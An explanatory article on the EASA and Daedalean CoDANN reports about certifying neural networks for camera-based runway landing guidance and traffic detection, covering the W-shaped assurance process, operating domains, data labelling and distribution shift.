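# The EASA and Daedalean studies on assuring neural networks for visual landing and air traffic detection

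## The two reports and the certification problem they address

Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) is the title of two reports, from 2020 and 2021, on how an aviation authority could certify a neural network for use in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and their equipment in the European Union, wrote them with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops autonomous flight control software. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the program's answers fit a collection of examples. The rules for aircraft software were developed for programs that people write line by line. EASA and Daedalean wanted to know how many of those rules still work for a neural network and what would have to be added. The 2020 report uses a Daedalean camera system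 that guides an aircraft to the runway as its test case, and the 2021 report uses one that spots other aircraft.

### How engineers assure ordinary flight software

The maker of a hydraulic pump can estimate from tests how often one will wear out and fail. Software does not wear out, but fails because of mistakes in its specification or code that are present from the first flight. Failure counts from tests are a poor guide to such mistakes, so authorities ask for evidence that the developers worked in a disciplined way and checked each other's work. The industry calls this approach development assurance or design assurance.

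Most of the guidance is in two documents. ARP4754A, a guideline from the engineering society SAE, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) draw the ARP4754A process as a V in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the current edition of the 2021 report. Down the left arm, engineers write requirements, first for the aircraft, then for each system, then for each item within a system (such as a computer), and then for that item's software and hardware. At the bottom, they write the code and build the hardware. Up the right arm, they put the parts together and verify them, starting with the software and hardware and finishing with the aircraft, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. Verification here means showing that a product meets its requirements.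 Validation, which engineers do on the way down, checks whether those requirements are the right ones.

The V-model depends on tracing requirements to code and code back to requirements. Suppose a system must warn the pilot when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. An engineer can point to the lines of code that compare the height with 500 and check the gear. A reviewer can read those lines, and a tester can try 501 feet and 499. Code that traces to no requirement may do something nobody asked for, so the developers have to justify it or remove it.

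The amount of this work an authority expects depends on the effects of a failure. Safety engineers list a system's failure conditions, meaning the effects a fault could have on the aircraft and its occupants, and grade each by severity. A catastrophic condition, typically the loss of the aircraft, calls for design assurance level (DAL) A. Hazardous, major and minor conditions call for levels B, C and D, and level E covers faults that have no effect on safety. Developers must provide the most evidence at level A, and people who did not write the code must check more of it. DO-178C sets no objectives for level E.

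### What changes when the function comes from data

EASA (2020) wrote in its first AI Roadmap, published a month before the 2020 report, that data-driven learning techniques "cannot be assessed through traditional approaches". Nobody can write down, as a list of conditions on pixels, what makes a patch of an image an aircraft, which is the main reason to use a network. So on the left arm of the V, no chain of smaller requirements leads from the top-level requirement (detect the aircraft in view) to the code.

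Cima and colleagues estimate that a network that finds objects in 12-megapixel images can have on the order of 100 million parameters, and they note that the weights of a deep network have no explicit meaning. An engineer can't point to the weight that recognises a propeller, for example. A person can, however, read a small decision tree or a linear model with fewer than ten variables.

Testing is also less informative for neural networks. At its stricter levels, DO-178C requires developers to show that their tests exercise the structure of the code, down to individual decisions. The code that runs a network is mostly a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions with few decisions, so a handful of images may exercise nearly all of it. Those tests would show that the arithmetic runs, but not whether the network can find a runway in haze.

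Looking for untraced code also cannot reveal an unintended function that a neural network learned from its training data. In Daedalean's own example, a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The error came from the training images and was not in any line of code. Those images included R66 helicopters, whose rotor rests on a part with roughly the triangular outline of a cone, and Cima and colleagues hint that this resemblance explains the mistake.

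According to the partners' press release, reprinted in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), existing development assurance offers no means of compliance for machine learning, meaning there is no agreed way for an applicant to show that such a system meets the rules. Xwing, an American developer of automated aircraft, ran into the same gap. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Xwing engineers, compares a radar-based traffic detector with a camera-based one that uses machine learning. It contrasts the usual bottom-up method, which starts from physics, with the top-down one that machine learning requires, and proposes treating training data like the design data in an ordinary certification. It does not work out how to validate a model against performance requirements. EASA and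 Daedalean put much of their effort into that problem, and their answer borrows from the statistics of machine learning.

Both reports deal with supervised learning, a way to approximate a function $f$ that nobody can program directly. The developers collect pairs of an input $x$, such as an image, and the right answer $f(x)$, which a person has often marked by hand. They divide the pairs into three sets. A computer adjusts each candidate model's weights to fit the training set, and the developers keep the model that does best on the validation set. They hold back the test set until the end, because a model chosen for doing well on certain images will look better on those images than on others.

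To say how good the resulting model $\hat f$ is, one needs a metric $m$ that measures how far an answer lies from the truth, for instance the distance in pixels between the predicted and the actual position of an object. The in-sample error is the average over the data $D$ that the developers trained on:

$$E_{in}(\hat f, D, m) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,f(x))\in D} m\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big)$$

The out-of-sample error is the average that one should expect over new inputs from the same source:

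$$E_{out}(\hat f, m) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[m\big(\hat f(x), f(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ stands for everything the system may meet in operation, together with how likely each case is. The difference between the two errors is the generalization gap. If a network is off by 2 pixels on average over its training images and would be off by 9 on new ones, the gap is 7 pixels, but the 9-pixel error is what matters for safety. Developers can only estimate that error or prove a limit on it, because it covers images that no camera has taken yet.

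EASA and Daedalean propose that an argument about out-of-sample error can serve much of the purpose that tracing serves for ordinary code. They call the activities behind this argument learning assurance. Cima and colleagues hold that the data, the development process and the mathematics together explain the system as a whole, and that this explanation is stronger than any available for complex human decisions. That seems too strong. The guarantee concerns an average, holds only with a stated probability, and does not explain any single mistake. It also lapses when an aircraft meets conditions that the data did not represent. EASA and Daedalean acknowledge this last point and call the correct identification of the operating conditions a crucial assumption. They also exclude systems that go on learning in service, so in both reports the weights stay fixed once the network flies.

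### The partnership and its terms

EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018 and then worked with Daedalean under two innovation partnership contracts. Under such contracts, the agency studies a new technology with a company before anyone applies for approval. The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and the second from July 2020 to May 2021.

Staff from EASA and Daedalean wrote both reports. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists nine authors for the 2020 report, four from EASA and five from Daedalean. The 2021 report has thirteen, six from EASA and seven from Daedalean. Six people worked on both reports. The principal authors of the 2021 report were Xavier Henriquel, a safety assessment expert at EASA, and Corentin Perret-Gentil of Daedalean.

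Only part of the work is public. The partners released a 104-page extract of the 135-page 2020 report and, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021), a 113-page extract of the 136-page 2021 report. According to EASA's publication page for *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the 2021 extract omitted an appendix on graphics processors for confidentiality reasons, and Daedalean made the appendix public in January 2024.

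Daedalean holds the copyright in the 2021 report exclusively, although nearly half of its authors worked for the regulator. In a disclaimer at the front, the authors state that nothing in it is binding advice and that nobody should take from it any expectation about a future certification or approval. A company that later applies for a certificate therefore cannot hold EASA to a sentence in the report, and EASA has not adopted the text as a rule. (Its non-binding guidance for machine learning, first out for consultation in April 2021, is a separate document.)

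The two partners also described the 2020 result in different tones. In the press release they claimed that their calculations showed it was feasible to guarantee the safety of neural networks at the appropriate levels of criticality, though David Haber, Daedalean's head of machine learning, added that full certification needed more work. On its own website, EASA called the report "a first major step" and noted that it rested on certain assumptions and one specific use case. The following year, EASA (2021) wrote without those qualifications that the first project had shown feasibility. At that stage the claim rested on analysis, and neither project ended in a certificate.

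### The W-shaped process

The best-known product of the 2020 report is a development process in the shape of a W. EASA and Daedalean kept the top of the V, where engineers set requirements for a system and finally check them. In place of the single descent into code they put two descents. The left one ends in a trained model and the right one in that model running on flight hardware. In its slides for a symposium that November, EASA (2020) drew the safety assessment as a further activity running alongside the W. The steps are these:

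1. Requirements management. Engineers proceed as under ARP4754A and produce the requirements for the machine learning component.
2. Data management. The team collects, labels and processes the data and divides it into training, validation and test sets. The requirements determine what belongs in the sets, so the team can check one against the other.
3. Learning process management. Before any training starts, the team fixes the metrics, the strategy for choosing among models, the network designs that it will try, and the hardware and software on which it will train them.
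4. Model training. The team trains candidates and compares them on the validation set, round after round, until it has one best model.
5. Learning process verification. The team runs that one model on the test set. It estimates how the model will do on new data and studies the cases where it fails, and these findings can go to the safety engineers. Cima and colleagues correct the 2020 report on this step, because its wording could suggest that the test set plays a part in the cycle of training and validation. It does not. Trying several models on the test set is possible, but without careful control it can invalidate the guarantee.
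6. Model implementation. Engineers turn the model into something that runs on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training. They may have to simplify the model to make it fast enough.
7. Inference model verification and integration. Engineers check execution time and memory use, as they would for any flight software. They also check accuracy again, since the previous step may have changed the network's answers.
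8. Independent data and learning verification. Reviewers return to the data. They check that the team used each set correctly throughout, and that the sets cover the required conditions completely and in the right proportions. In 2020 this step was simply called data verification; the new name came with EASA's guidance of 2021.
9. Requirements verification. The process rejoins ARP4754A, and engineers check the component and then the system against the requirements from the start.

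Requirements are still traced in this scheme, but to data and test results instead of code. For example, the traffic detector must work from one hour after sunrise. No line of code corresponds to that condition, but there should be photographs from that hour in all three data sets, and a test result for them. Steps 2 and 8 are therefore especially important, because a missing condition can go unnoticed there, as a missing requirement can in ordinary software. Training also differs from compilation, the step that turns written code into something a computer can run. A compiler should preserve what the programmer wrote, whereas Cima and colleagues observe that the whole training process, from the data to the specialised hardware, shapes the result.

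The 2020 report laid out the whole W but concentrated on data quality, training and evaluation, and what one can prove about a model's errors on new data. It also included a safety assessment of the landing system. It mostly treated the network as a mathematical function and left aside the computers that train it and run it in flight. That left steps 6 and 7 for the second project, along with the hardware and software tools behind every step.

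The second project also covered explainability, meaning the information a person can get about how a system reaches its output. It returned to three questions that the 2020 report had opened: how to detect in flight that an image is unlike the training data, how to combine the network with conventional tracking software, and which assurance level to assign to the network itself. Cima and colleagues write that the partners had then investigated every step of the W. The partners offered a worked method for some steps and a survey of options and their risks for others, and they marked points that still needed research, industry standards and trial certifications.

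## What the landing and traffic detection systems do

Each of Daedalean's two systems turns an image from a camera on the aircraft into numbers that a pilot or another computer can use. Cima and colleagues describe both systems as having the same four parts: a camera, software that prepares the image, a neural network, and software that filters the network's outputs and tracks them over time.

### From an image to landing guidance

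At larger airports, an instrument landing system (ILS) sends out radio beams that show pilots how far they are left or right of the ideal approach path, and how far above or below it. Daedalean's landing system gives similar guidance from a camera, so the airfield needs no equipment. The most detailed description of it is *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), which Daedalean staff wrote in a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Part of the report's case for the system is that, according to EASA figures, 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen in the landing phase.

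In its machine learning guidance, EASA summarises the use case from the 2020 report and the FAA report together. It describes a network that takes 512 by 512 pixel images, classifies whether a runway is present and draws a box around it. The system in the FAA report adds a second network, which measures the runway once the first has found it.

The camera takes six images a second, each 4096 by 3000 pixels. The first network, the runway detector, outputs boxes around possible runways, each with a confidence score. Ordinary software joins the boxes from successive images into tracks, each a series of detections that should all belong to one object. For each track it runs a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts where an object should appear next and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The software adds a box to a track if it is close to the predicted position, and starts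 a new track if the box fits none. The display offers a runway for selection only when its track has enough detections and a high enough confidence. If detections stop coming, the software eventually drops the track.

The pilot selects one of these runways, or the flight plan specifies it. Software enlarges the box around the runway to three times its size, crops the image to that box and rescales the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. The second network, the runway extractor, turns the crop into six numbers. Two give the vanishing point, where the runway's long edges would meet if extended. Three are angles that describe how the runway lies in the image, and the last is a distance in pixels to the threshold, the near end of the runway. The system needs at least six numbers because the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway) has six unknowns.

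Balduzzi and colleagues decided against having the network find the four corners of the runway because trees or weather can hide a corner, and the nearest corners leave the picture once the aircraft has passed the threshold. Small mistakes also matter more with corners, because the altitude estimate depends on the angle between the runway's edges in the image, and an error of a few pixels at one corner can change that angle a lot.

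The extractor consists of four networks with the same design, each with about 2.25 million weights, which Daedalean trained from different random starting points. The system averages their estimates. Each network also outputs 21 numbers that describe the uncertainty in its six estimates, and differences between the networks' estimates add to the total uncertainty.

An ordinary program, the pose converter, then calculates the aircraft's pose from the six numbers with an exact formula. It needs one thing that no single image can supply, which is scale. A runway 20 metres wide at a distance of one kilometre looks the same as a runway 40 metres wide at two. In the simplest case, an object of real width $W$ that appears $w$ pixels wide lies at a distance

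$$d = \frac{f\,W}{w}$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. The program therefore looks up the runway's width in an onboard database, which also holds its name, slope and the coordinates of both ends. An error in that entry carries straight through. If the listed width is 5% too small, the system places the aircraft 5% too close and 5% too low, although still at the right angle to the runway. Much the same thing happened on a test flight in 2021, when a slightly wrong width made the system underestimate distance and altitude. No check on the network could have caught this, because the network had done its job.

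A second Kalman filter smooths the pose from image to image, using a model of how an aircraft descends. The system then sends its results to the aircraft's data bus, the shared connection between its instruments. The results include the position, the horizontal and vertical deviation from the chosen approach path, an uncertainty for each, and flags that show whether the values are valid. Guidance stops 0.3 nautical miles before the threshold, so the pilot or another system has to complete the landing.

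The development display also draws the runway's calculated outline over the camera image. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the outline looks right and the database is correct, the pose must be right too, whatever happened inside the network. This lets the pilot check the pose without any knowledge of neural networks. But the check will catch large errors better than small ones, because an outline that is a pixel or two off still looks right. As the problem with the corners shows, a small error in the image can mean a larger one in altitude.

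### From an image to a list of aircraft

The traffic system takes images of 4290 by 2800 pixels, about 12 megapixels, from a camera that points forward from the aircraft's nose. Cima and colleagues assume a single camera for simplicity but expect a real installation to have several. The pre-processing software masks any parts of the aircraft that are in view, adjusts the colour channels to a standard average and spread, and cuts each image into at least 54 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.

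Splitting the image into tiles saves memory on the computer that runs the network. Shrinking the image would also save memory, but it would erase distant aircraft. If the camera's view is 70 degrees wide, a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 10 pixels wide at three kilometres. Shrinking the whole image to a width of 512 pixels would reduce the aircraft to about one pixel.

Each tile goes to a convolutional neural network, a type that applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so that it can respond to a shape wherever the shape appears. The network returns a set of boxes, which for most tiles should be empty. Each box has a position, a width and height, a category and a confidence value. The last two usually come from one set of scores, with one score for each kind of object and one for "no object". Cima and colleagues give these four examples:

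| Example | Fixed-wing | Rotorcraft | Drone | Unknown | No object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.9 |

A is an aeroplane and D is empty sky, but C is harder to use. It almost certainly contains an object, but the scores are split evenly between aeroplane and helicopter. If the software goes by the highest single score, it gets 0.45 and might discard the box, but if it adds up the four object scores, it gets 0.9 and keeps it. Cima and colleagues leave this choice to the requirements of the system that uses the output. Adding the scores looks like the better rule for avoiding collisions, since a pilot has to avoid the object whether it is an aeroplane or a helicopter.

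The boxes then go to filtering and tracking software. It subtracts the movement of the camera's own aircraft, because otherwise a turn would make a stationary object appear to race across the sky. Depending on the type of network, it may also have to merge overlapping boxes. The tracker then does five things:

- It creates a tentative track when a box fits no existing track. Tentative tracks stay inside the system.
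- It confirms a tentative track, which then becomes part of the output.
- It associates each new box with an existing track where one fits.
- It extrapolates a track with a model of the object's movement when the network misses the object in some images, or when the network runs more slowly than the rest of the system.
- It deletes tentative tracks that never get confirmation and confirmed tracks that no longer receive boxes.

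With the tracker, a glint of light that the network mistakes for an aircraft in only one image should never appear on the pilot's display, and an aircraft that the network misses for a moment should not vanish from it. But confirming a detection takes time, and two aircraft approaching each other at 100 metres a second lose 100 metres of separation for every second the tracker waits.

The system sends its list of confirmed tracks at a fixed rate, for example once a second. Each entry has an identifying number, a category, a time to collision, a relative position and size in metres, and the corresponding uncertainties. It also shows whether the latest values are measured or extrapolated and includes a small picture of the object. A separate message reports the health of the system.

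No database lists the wingspan of an unknown aircraft, so the problem of scale also affects estimates of its distance and size. Time to collision is less affected because the apparent size of an object approaching head-on at a steady speed doubles each time the remaining time halves, whatever its actual size.

### Why only perception is learned

EASA breaks the landing system down into 22 low-level functions, such as capturing the image, smoothing the pose and testing the components at power-up. Conventional hardware and software perform 20 of them. Neural networks perform the other two, detecting the runway's position in an image and computing its geometry from the cropped image.

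Daedalean chose ordinary software for the tracker because it makes the safety analysis easier, although researchers have built trackers that learn from data, some of which Cima and colleagues cite. DO-178C already covers ordinary software of this kind, so engineers need learning assurance only for the networks. The rest of the system still depends on what the network passes on, so the tracker cannot track a glider if the network never draws a box around it.

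As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the landing system does not get better at an unfamiliar runway by landing there several times, because its weights stay fixed in flight. Test-set results apply only to the weights that were tested. If the weights changed after every landing, each aircraft in a fleet would soon carry a different, untested network.

### Advice to a pilot or input to a flight computer

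The 2021 report describes two operational concepts for traffic detection, both with the same aircraft types and flying conditions. In the first, a pilot sees the traffic on a cockpit display and decides what to do. In the second, the output goes to a fully autonomous flight control system, and no pilot sees it.

In both concepts, the output first goes to the aircraft's detect and avoid system, which combines information on nearby traffic from several sources. One of these is usually the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to other aircraft and locates them from their transponders' replies. TCAS cannot detect aircraft without a working transponder, which Cima and colleagues call non-cooperative traffic. Gliders and small drones commonly lack one. A camera can detect these aircraft, but only in daylight and clear air, and only within its field of view. Cima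 and colleagues therefore intend the camera to supplement TCAS rather than replace it.

The first concept requires different symbols for traffic from the camera and traffic from TCAS, so the pilot can tell them apart. The display may also show a small picture of each object, which helps the pilot find it outside the window and check that it is an aircraft. The picture must remain optional, with the crew able to act safely without it.

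The second concept doesn't use symbols or pictures, but it depends heavily on the health message. A pilot can notice that the light is failing and trust the display less, whereas a flight computer can rely only on the status data in that message. Cima and colleagues therefore want a higher-level system to restore the safety margins when the detector reports a drop in performance, whether from a fault or poor light. The aircraft also sends the detector its height above the ground, and below a set height the system suppresses its output and reports that it has done so.

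Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same two uses for the landing system. In one, the pilot selects a runway on the display and follows the guidance, much as with an ILS. In the other, the flight plan specifies the runway and the guidance feeds an autopilot. EASA places the pilot version in the lowest category of its AI classification, "human augmentation", reasoning that it offers information without suggesting actions. That classification is a little lenient, because one of the 22 functions is to signal when the pilot should abandon a landing.

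Daedalean aimed first to offer both systems as pilot aids. According to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*, it was working with the avionics maker Avidyne to bring them to existing light aircraft and helicopters. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told the magazine Vertical that the company also connects its camera-based navigation to a partner's flight management system, which links to the autopilot. He described a 70-nautical-mile flight in a Bell OH-58 helicopter, without satellite navigation, that used the traffic detector on the way and the landing guidance at the end.

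### A known runway and unknown traffic

The two systems share much of their design, and Balduzzi and colleagues say that their runway detector can be seen as the same system as the traffic detector. Detecting a runway is much easier, however, because it stays in one place, has standard markings and appears in a database before the flight begins. The pilot or the flight plan has also chosen the runway, so a false detection elsewhere often does little harm. On one test flight between airports, the runway detector briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the two ends of a runway, but a pilot who was not about to land would have had no reason to select it.

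Nobody can list in advance every aircraft that a traffic detector will meet. Aircraft differ in shape, size and colour, and they may appear from any direction. The network also needs an "unknown" category for objects that fit no other. Some objects that are not aircraft can look like one, such as the traffic cone that passed for a helicopter.

Traffic is also rare, so nearly all the images the network processes show empty sky. At one image a second and 54 tiles per image, it processes 194,400 tiles an hour. If it drew a false box in one tile out of 10,000, the tracker would have to remove about 19 false boxes an hour.

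Missed detections are also harder for a pilot to notice with traffic than with runways. A pilot on final approach expects a runway, so a display without one is plainly wrong, but an empty traffic display looks the same whether the sky is clear or the network has missed an aircraft. Traffic data are also harder to collect. Daedalean can photograph a runway on as many approaches as its budget allows, but close encounters between aircraft are uncommon and dangerous to stage.

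## From operating conditions to data

The error measured on test images predicts the error in flight only if the camera will see similar kinds of images, in similar proportions, in service. Developers therefore have to determine what the camera will see before they collect data. They start from the operational domain, the stated set of conditions in which the function must work, and must derive from it a probability distribution over images.

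### The stated limits

Cima and colleagues give operating limits for the traffic detector, and Balduzzi and colleagues give them for the landing system:

| Condition | Traffic detection | Landing guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Flight rules | Visual flight, by day | Visual flight, by day |
| Place | Airspace classes D to G | Approach to an active, marked, hard-surface runway in the database |
| Height above ground | 300 ft to at least 15,000 ft | 100 to 2,300 ft |
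| Distance | At least 10 m from the other aircraft | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the runway |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | Up to 30° | Up to 20° |
| Roll (bank) | Up to 60° | Up to 30° |
| Light | From 1 hour after sunrise to 1 hour before sunset | Sun more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | Visual flight minimums | At least 4 km |

The landing system must also work for descent angles between 2.5° and 8°, up to 5° to either side of the approach path, and in all seasons, as long as snow does not cover the markings. In airspace classes D to G, controllers do not keep visual flights apart from other traffic, so pilots must watch for other aircraft themselves.

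The limit on sun angle describes the light itself, while the limit on time of day allows different light depending on latitude and season. One hour after sunrise, the sun is about 14° high at the equator but only about 3° high at 60° north in midwinter. A team that photographed traffic over Florida in June and a team that did so over Finland in December could both meet the time-of-day limit with very different images.

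The ranges also depend on one another. An aircraft 2 nautical miles from the runway on the steepest permitted descent, 8°, is about 1,730 feet above it, so over level ground no aircraft within the other limits can reach 2,300 feet. Drawing heights and distances at random from the two ranges would produce many impossible approaches.

### From limits to a distribution

Limits say which images can occur, but the out-of-sample error also depends on how often each one occurs. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore write the space $\mathcal{X}$ over which it is an average as a pair, $\mathcal{X} = (X, P)$, where $X$ is the set of possible images and $P$ gives their probabilities. Training, validation and test sets must then satisfy

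$$(D_{train}, D_{val}, D_{test}) \sim \mathcal{X}^{n_{train}} \times \mathcal{X}^{n_{val}} \times \mathcal{X}^{n_{test}}$$

Every image in every set is drawn independently at random from the distribution that the system will meet in operation. The proofs that bound the error on unseen images rely on this condition.

Developers cannot write down $P$ directly for 12-megapixel images, but they can describe it through parameters of the flight that produces an image. For the landing system, Daedalean uses the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway, the height and direction of the sun, the season, the weather and whether the runway lights are on. It also records the surrounding terrain, the runway's type and size, and whether other runways are in view. Balduzzi and colleagues state that the joint distribution of these parameters, meaning how often each combination occurs, should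 follow from the concept of operations. They leave out the derivation "for the sake of brevity" and point to the distributions found in the data afterwards. This omission is serious because pilots may not encounter these conditions in the same proportions as in the data Daedalean collected.

EASA and Daedalean mention two additions to a list of parameters. Developers can measure properties of the images themselves, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. They can also run a learning algorithm over many unlabelled images to find a compact description of what the images have in common. This description can capture features that nobody thought to list, and nobody has to label the images. But it is harder to interpret, and it can only describe the flights on which the images were taken.

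### Requirements on the data

Engineers next turn the domain into requirements. Balduzzi and colleagues give a sample for the runway extractor, the network that measures the runway's geometry. Some are ordinary software requirements, for example that one run of the network takes less than 5 milliseconds. Others concern what the network must output. The rest say which images the data sets must contain:

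- The runway is completely visible.
- Brightness lies between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5.
- The distance, height and descent angle lie within the limits of the operational domain.

The figures for brightness and contrast are useful because a simple program can check them on any image, on the ground or in flight. But it is hard to tell from them why an image looks the way it does. Haze and a dirty lens could produce the same contrast and still affect the network differently.

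DO-200B is an existing aviation standard for data such as navigation databases, and the 2020 report applied the standard's quality requirements to machine learning. Accuracy means keeping labelling errors small, and completeness means having enough data from the right distribution. The amount needed depends on the model and the guarantee the developers want, and they may collect more data later if they have too little.

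### Collection and labelling

Daedalean collected images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States on rented and partner aircraft. The onboard computers could differ from those of the finished product, but the cameras were the same and saved uncompressed images in the format the system uses in flight. Three two-hour flights in Florida produced more than 40 approaches.

All recordings go into a store where staff can add files but never change or delete them. For each set of files, the store computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. Each set also includes the hashes of the sets it was made from. A reviewer can therefore trace a trained network back to the flights that supplied its data, much as a software reviewer traces code back to requirements.

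People then mark the runway in each image. A trained annotator needs about 20 seconds per image, or about 1,100 hours for the 200,000 real images in the FAA project. The marks are never exact, so Balduzzi and colleagues write each label as the true answer plus a small error, $f(x) + \varepsilon_x$. If the errors are random and average zero, a network trained on many images can still learn the right answer. Systematic errors are worse because the network learns them too. If every annotator places the runway threshold three pixels too high, so will the network, and testing will not detect the mistake because the test labels contain it as well. Daedalean therefore also compares labels with independent sources such as satellite positioning tracks.

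Daedalean uses ISO 2859, a standard for inspecting factory goods, to separate those who label data from those who use the labels. The development team requests a batch of labels, inspects a random sample, and accepts or rejects the whole batch. It may not correct any wrong labels it finds. If 2% of a batch of 10,000 labels are wrong and an inspector checks 100, the inspector will find about two errors, and correcting them would leave about 198 in the batch.

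Some labeling errors still get through. Daedalean examined the images on which the extractor seemed to do worst and found some where the network's output was correct and the label was wrong.

The data also included about 30,000 synthetic images from Imaginator, Daedalean's program for rendering landscapes and runways. Their labels are exact, and the program can produce conditions that are hard to fly in. However, even a realistic synthetic image does not come from the real distribution. Daedalean therefore kept synthetic images in a separate validation set and did not artificially alter the validation images. It did rotate, mirror, crop and change the brightness of the training images, producing about 100 million variants.

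### Separate sets and similar images

In Daedalean's procedure, staff mark some recordings as test data straight after the flight. Nobody labels or studies them until the final check. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements. If the two teams collect noticeably different images, the requirements are ambiguous. But if the requirements leave out a condition, both teams may leave it out too.

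For the FAA project, Daedalean did not collect a test set, because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have cost too much time and money. It used validation images instead, about 2,000 in each of several sets. These sets show how much the result depends on the way one separates images. For one of the extractor's six outputs, the distance to the threshold in the image, Balduzzi and colleagues report these errors from one point during training:

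| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Random images held back from the training recordings | 1.6 | 18.3 |
| Approaches at Buochs held back from training | 1.1 | 31.9 |
| Approaches in Florida held back from training | 1.8 | 12.9 |
| Approaches at Brno held back from training | 5.8 | 51.6 |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 |

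At six images a second, an image in the random set may have been taken a fraction of a second from a training image, so a good result on that set is close to a good result on the training set. On runways absent from the training data, the median error was more than ten times larger. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways, and they suggest using data from more runways, a simpler network or stronger alteration of the training images. The network's uncertainty estimates were also too small on the new runways. About 68% of the errors should have fallen within one estimated standard deviation, but only 27% did.

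Separating whole runways prevents a flattering test, but it does not make the images independent. An approach lasts about 90 seconds and yields 540 images, so 200,000 images amount to only about 370 approaches of that length. Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If $n$ images come in groups of $k$, and images in the same group have a correlation of $\rho$ in their errors, then they carry about as much information about the average as

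$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200,000 images are worth about 3,600, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about 740. Most of the labelling would then add very little. At a correlation of 0.1, labelling one image in 60 would keep about half of the information. For performance on a new runway, the relevant number is closer to the number of different runways in the data, and that is small at 14 airports. A proof that assumes 200,000 independent draws would give a guarantee that the data do not support.

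In principle, nearly independent images are easier to collect for traffic detection than for landing, because the aircraft in view change. But each encounter also produces a series of similar images, and encounters are scarce.

### The independent check

The file store records which images went into each model, so reviewers can use it to check how the team used each dataset when they return to the data near the end of the W-shaped process. The FAA project had no test set, so the team could not have misused one.

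Checking the data sets against the operational domain is harder. EASA calls data complete if they cover the whole domain, and representative if they cover it in the same proportions as real operation. A data set can be one without the other. Daedalean periodically compared its recordings with the operating parameters to find gaps, then planned further flights to fill them.

It also looked for signs that the domain itself was wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues blurred small squares of an image one at a time and measured how much the estimated position of the aircraft changed. A network that relied on a hangar or a nearby road would work only at airfields that had one, and the data requirements would have to include that condition. The extractor reacted mostly to the runway's lines and corners and to the horizon. At Buochs, however, the surroundings mattered more and the corners less as the aircraft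 came closer. Blurring the whole background almost always caused much smaller errors than blurring the runway. This is decent evidence that the network uses the right part of the image, but it comes from three approaches and cannot reveal a condition that appears in none of them.

### Rare conditions and missing ones

The landing system's list has more than ten parameters. Dividing only ten of them into five ranges each gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, combinations. The 200,000 real images could cover at most 2% of these. Labeling one example of each combination, at 20 seconds an image, would take about 54,000 hours.

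This does not refute the statistical argument, which doesn't depend on covering every combination. Estimating an average requires only a fair sample, just as a poll of 1,000 people can be accurate without including someone of every age, income and occupation in every town. But the poll provides almost no information about any particular combination, and neither does the test set. The test set may show that a network is right 99% of the time on average even if the network fails every time the sun is low on the left over a snowy field.

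The two aims of the independent check conflict. To cover rare conditions, a team must sample them more often than they occur. But the resulting test set no longer represents normal operation, so its average error no longer estimates the error in flight.

Getting the proportions wrong can matter a great deal. Suppose that a network has an error rate of 1% in normal conditions and 50% in one rare condition, say a low sun directly behind the runway. The rare condition makes up 0.1% of the test images but 2% of the images on real flights. Then

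$$E_{test} = 0.999 \times 1\% + 0.001 \times 50\% \approx 1.05\%$$

$$E_{flight} = 0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 1.98\%$$

The real error rate is nearly twice the measured one. A larger test set with the same proportions would only make the 1.05% estimate more precise, and a proof that assumes the test distribution would still be valid but would not apply to the conditions of actual flights. The rare condition is easy to overlook, since only about two of 2,000 test images would show it. This mismatch between test data and operating conditions is called distribution shift.

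If the error on each image lies between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than the share of probability that is in the wrong place. Here 1.9% of the images are in the wrong condition, so the averages can differ by at most 1.9 percentage points, and they actually differ by 0.93. This limit is reassuring only if a system can tolerate that much additional error and someone knows how far the proportions are off.

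The usual remedy is to test each important condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs. With 200 test images of a low sun, Daedalean would discover the 50% error rate and could calculate the overall error for any share $p$ of such flights as $1\% + 49\% \times p$. It could also exclude the condition from the operational domain, which may be the better choice, because a low average error does not help a pilot whose whole approach is into the sun. A monitor that looks for images from outside the domain would not help with this shift, because the low-sun images are within the domain and are only more common than the developers assumed.

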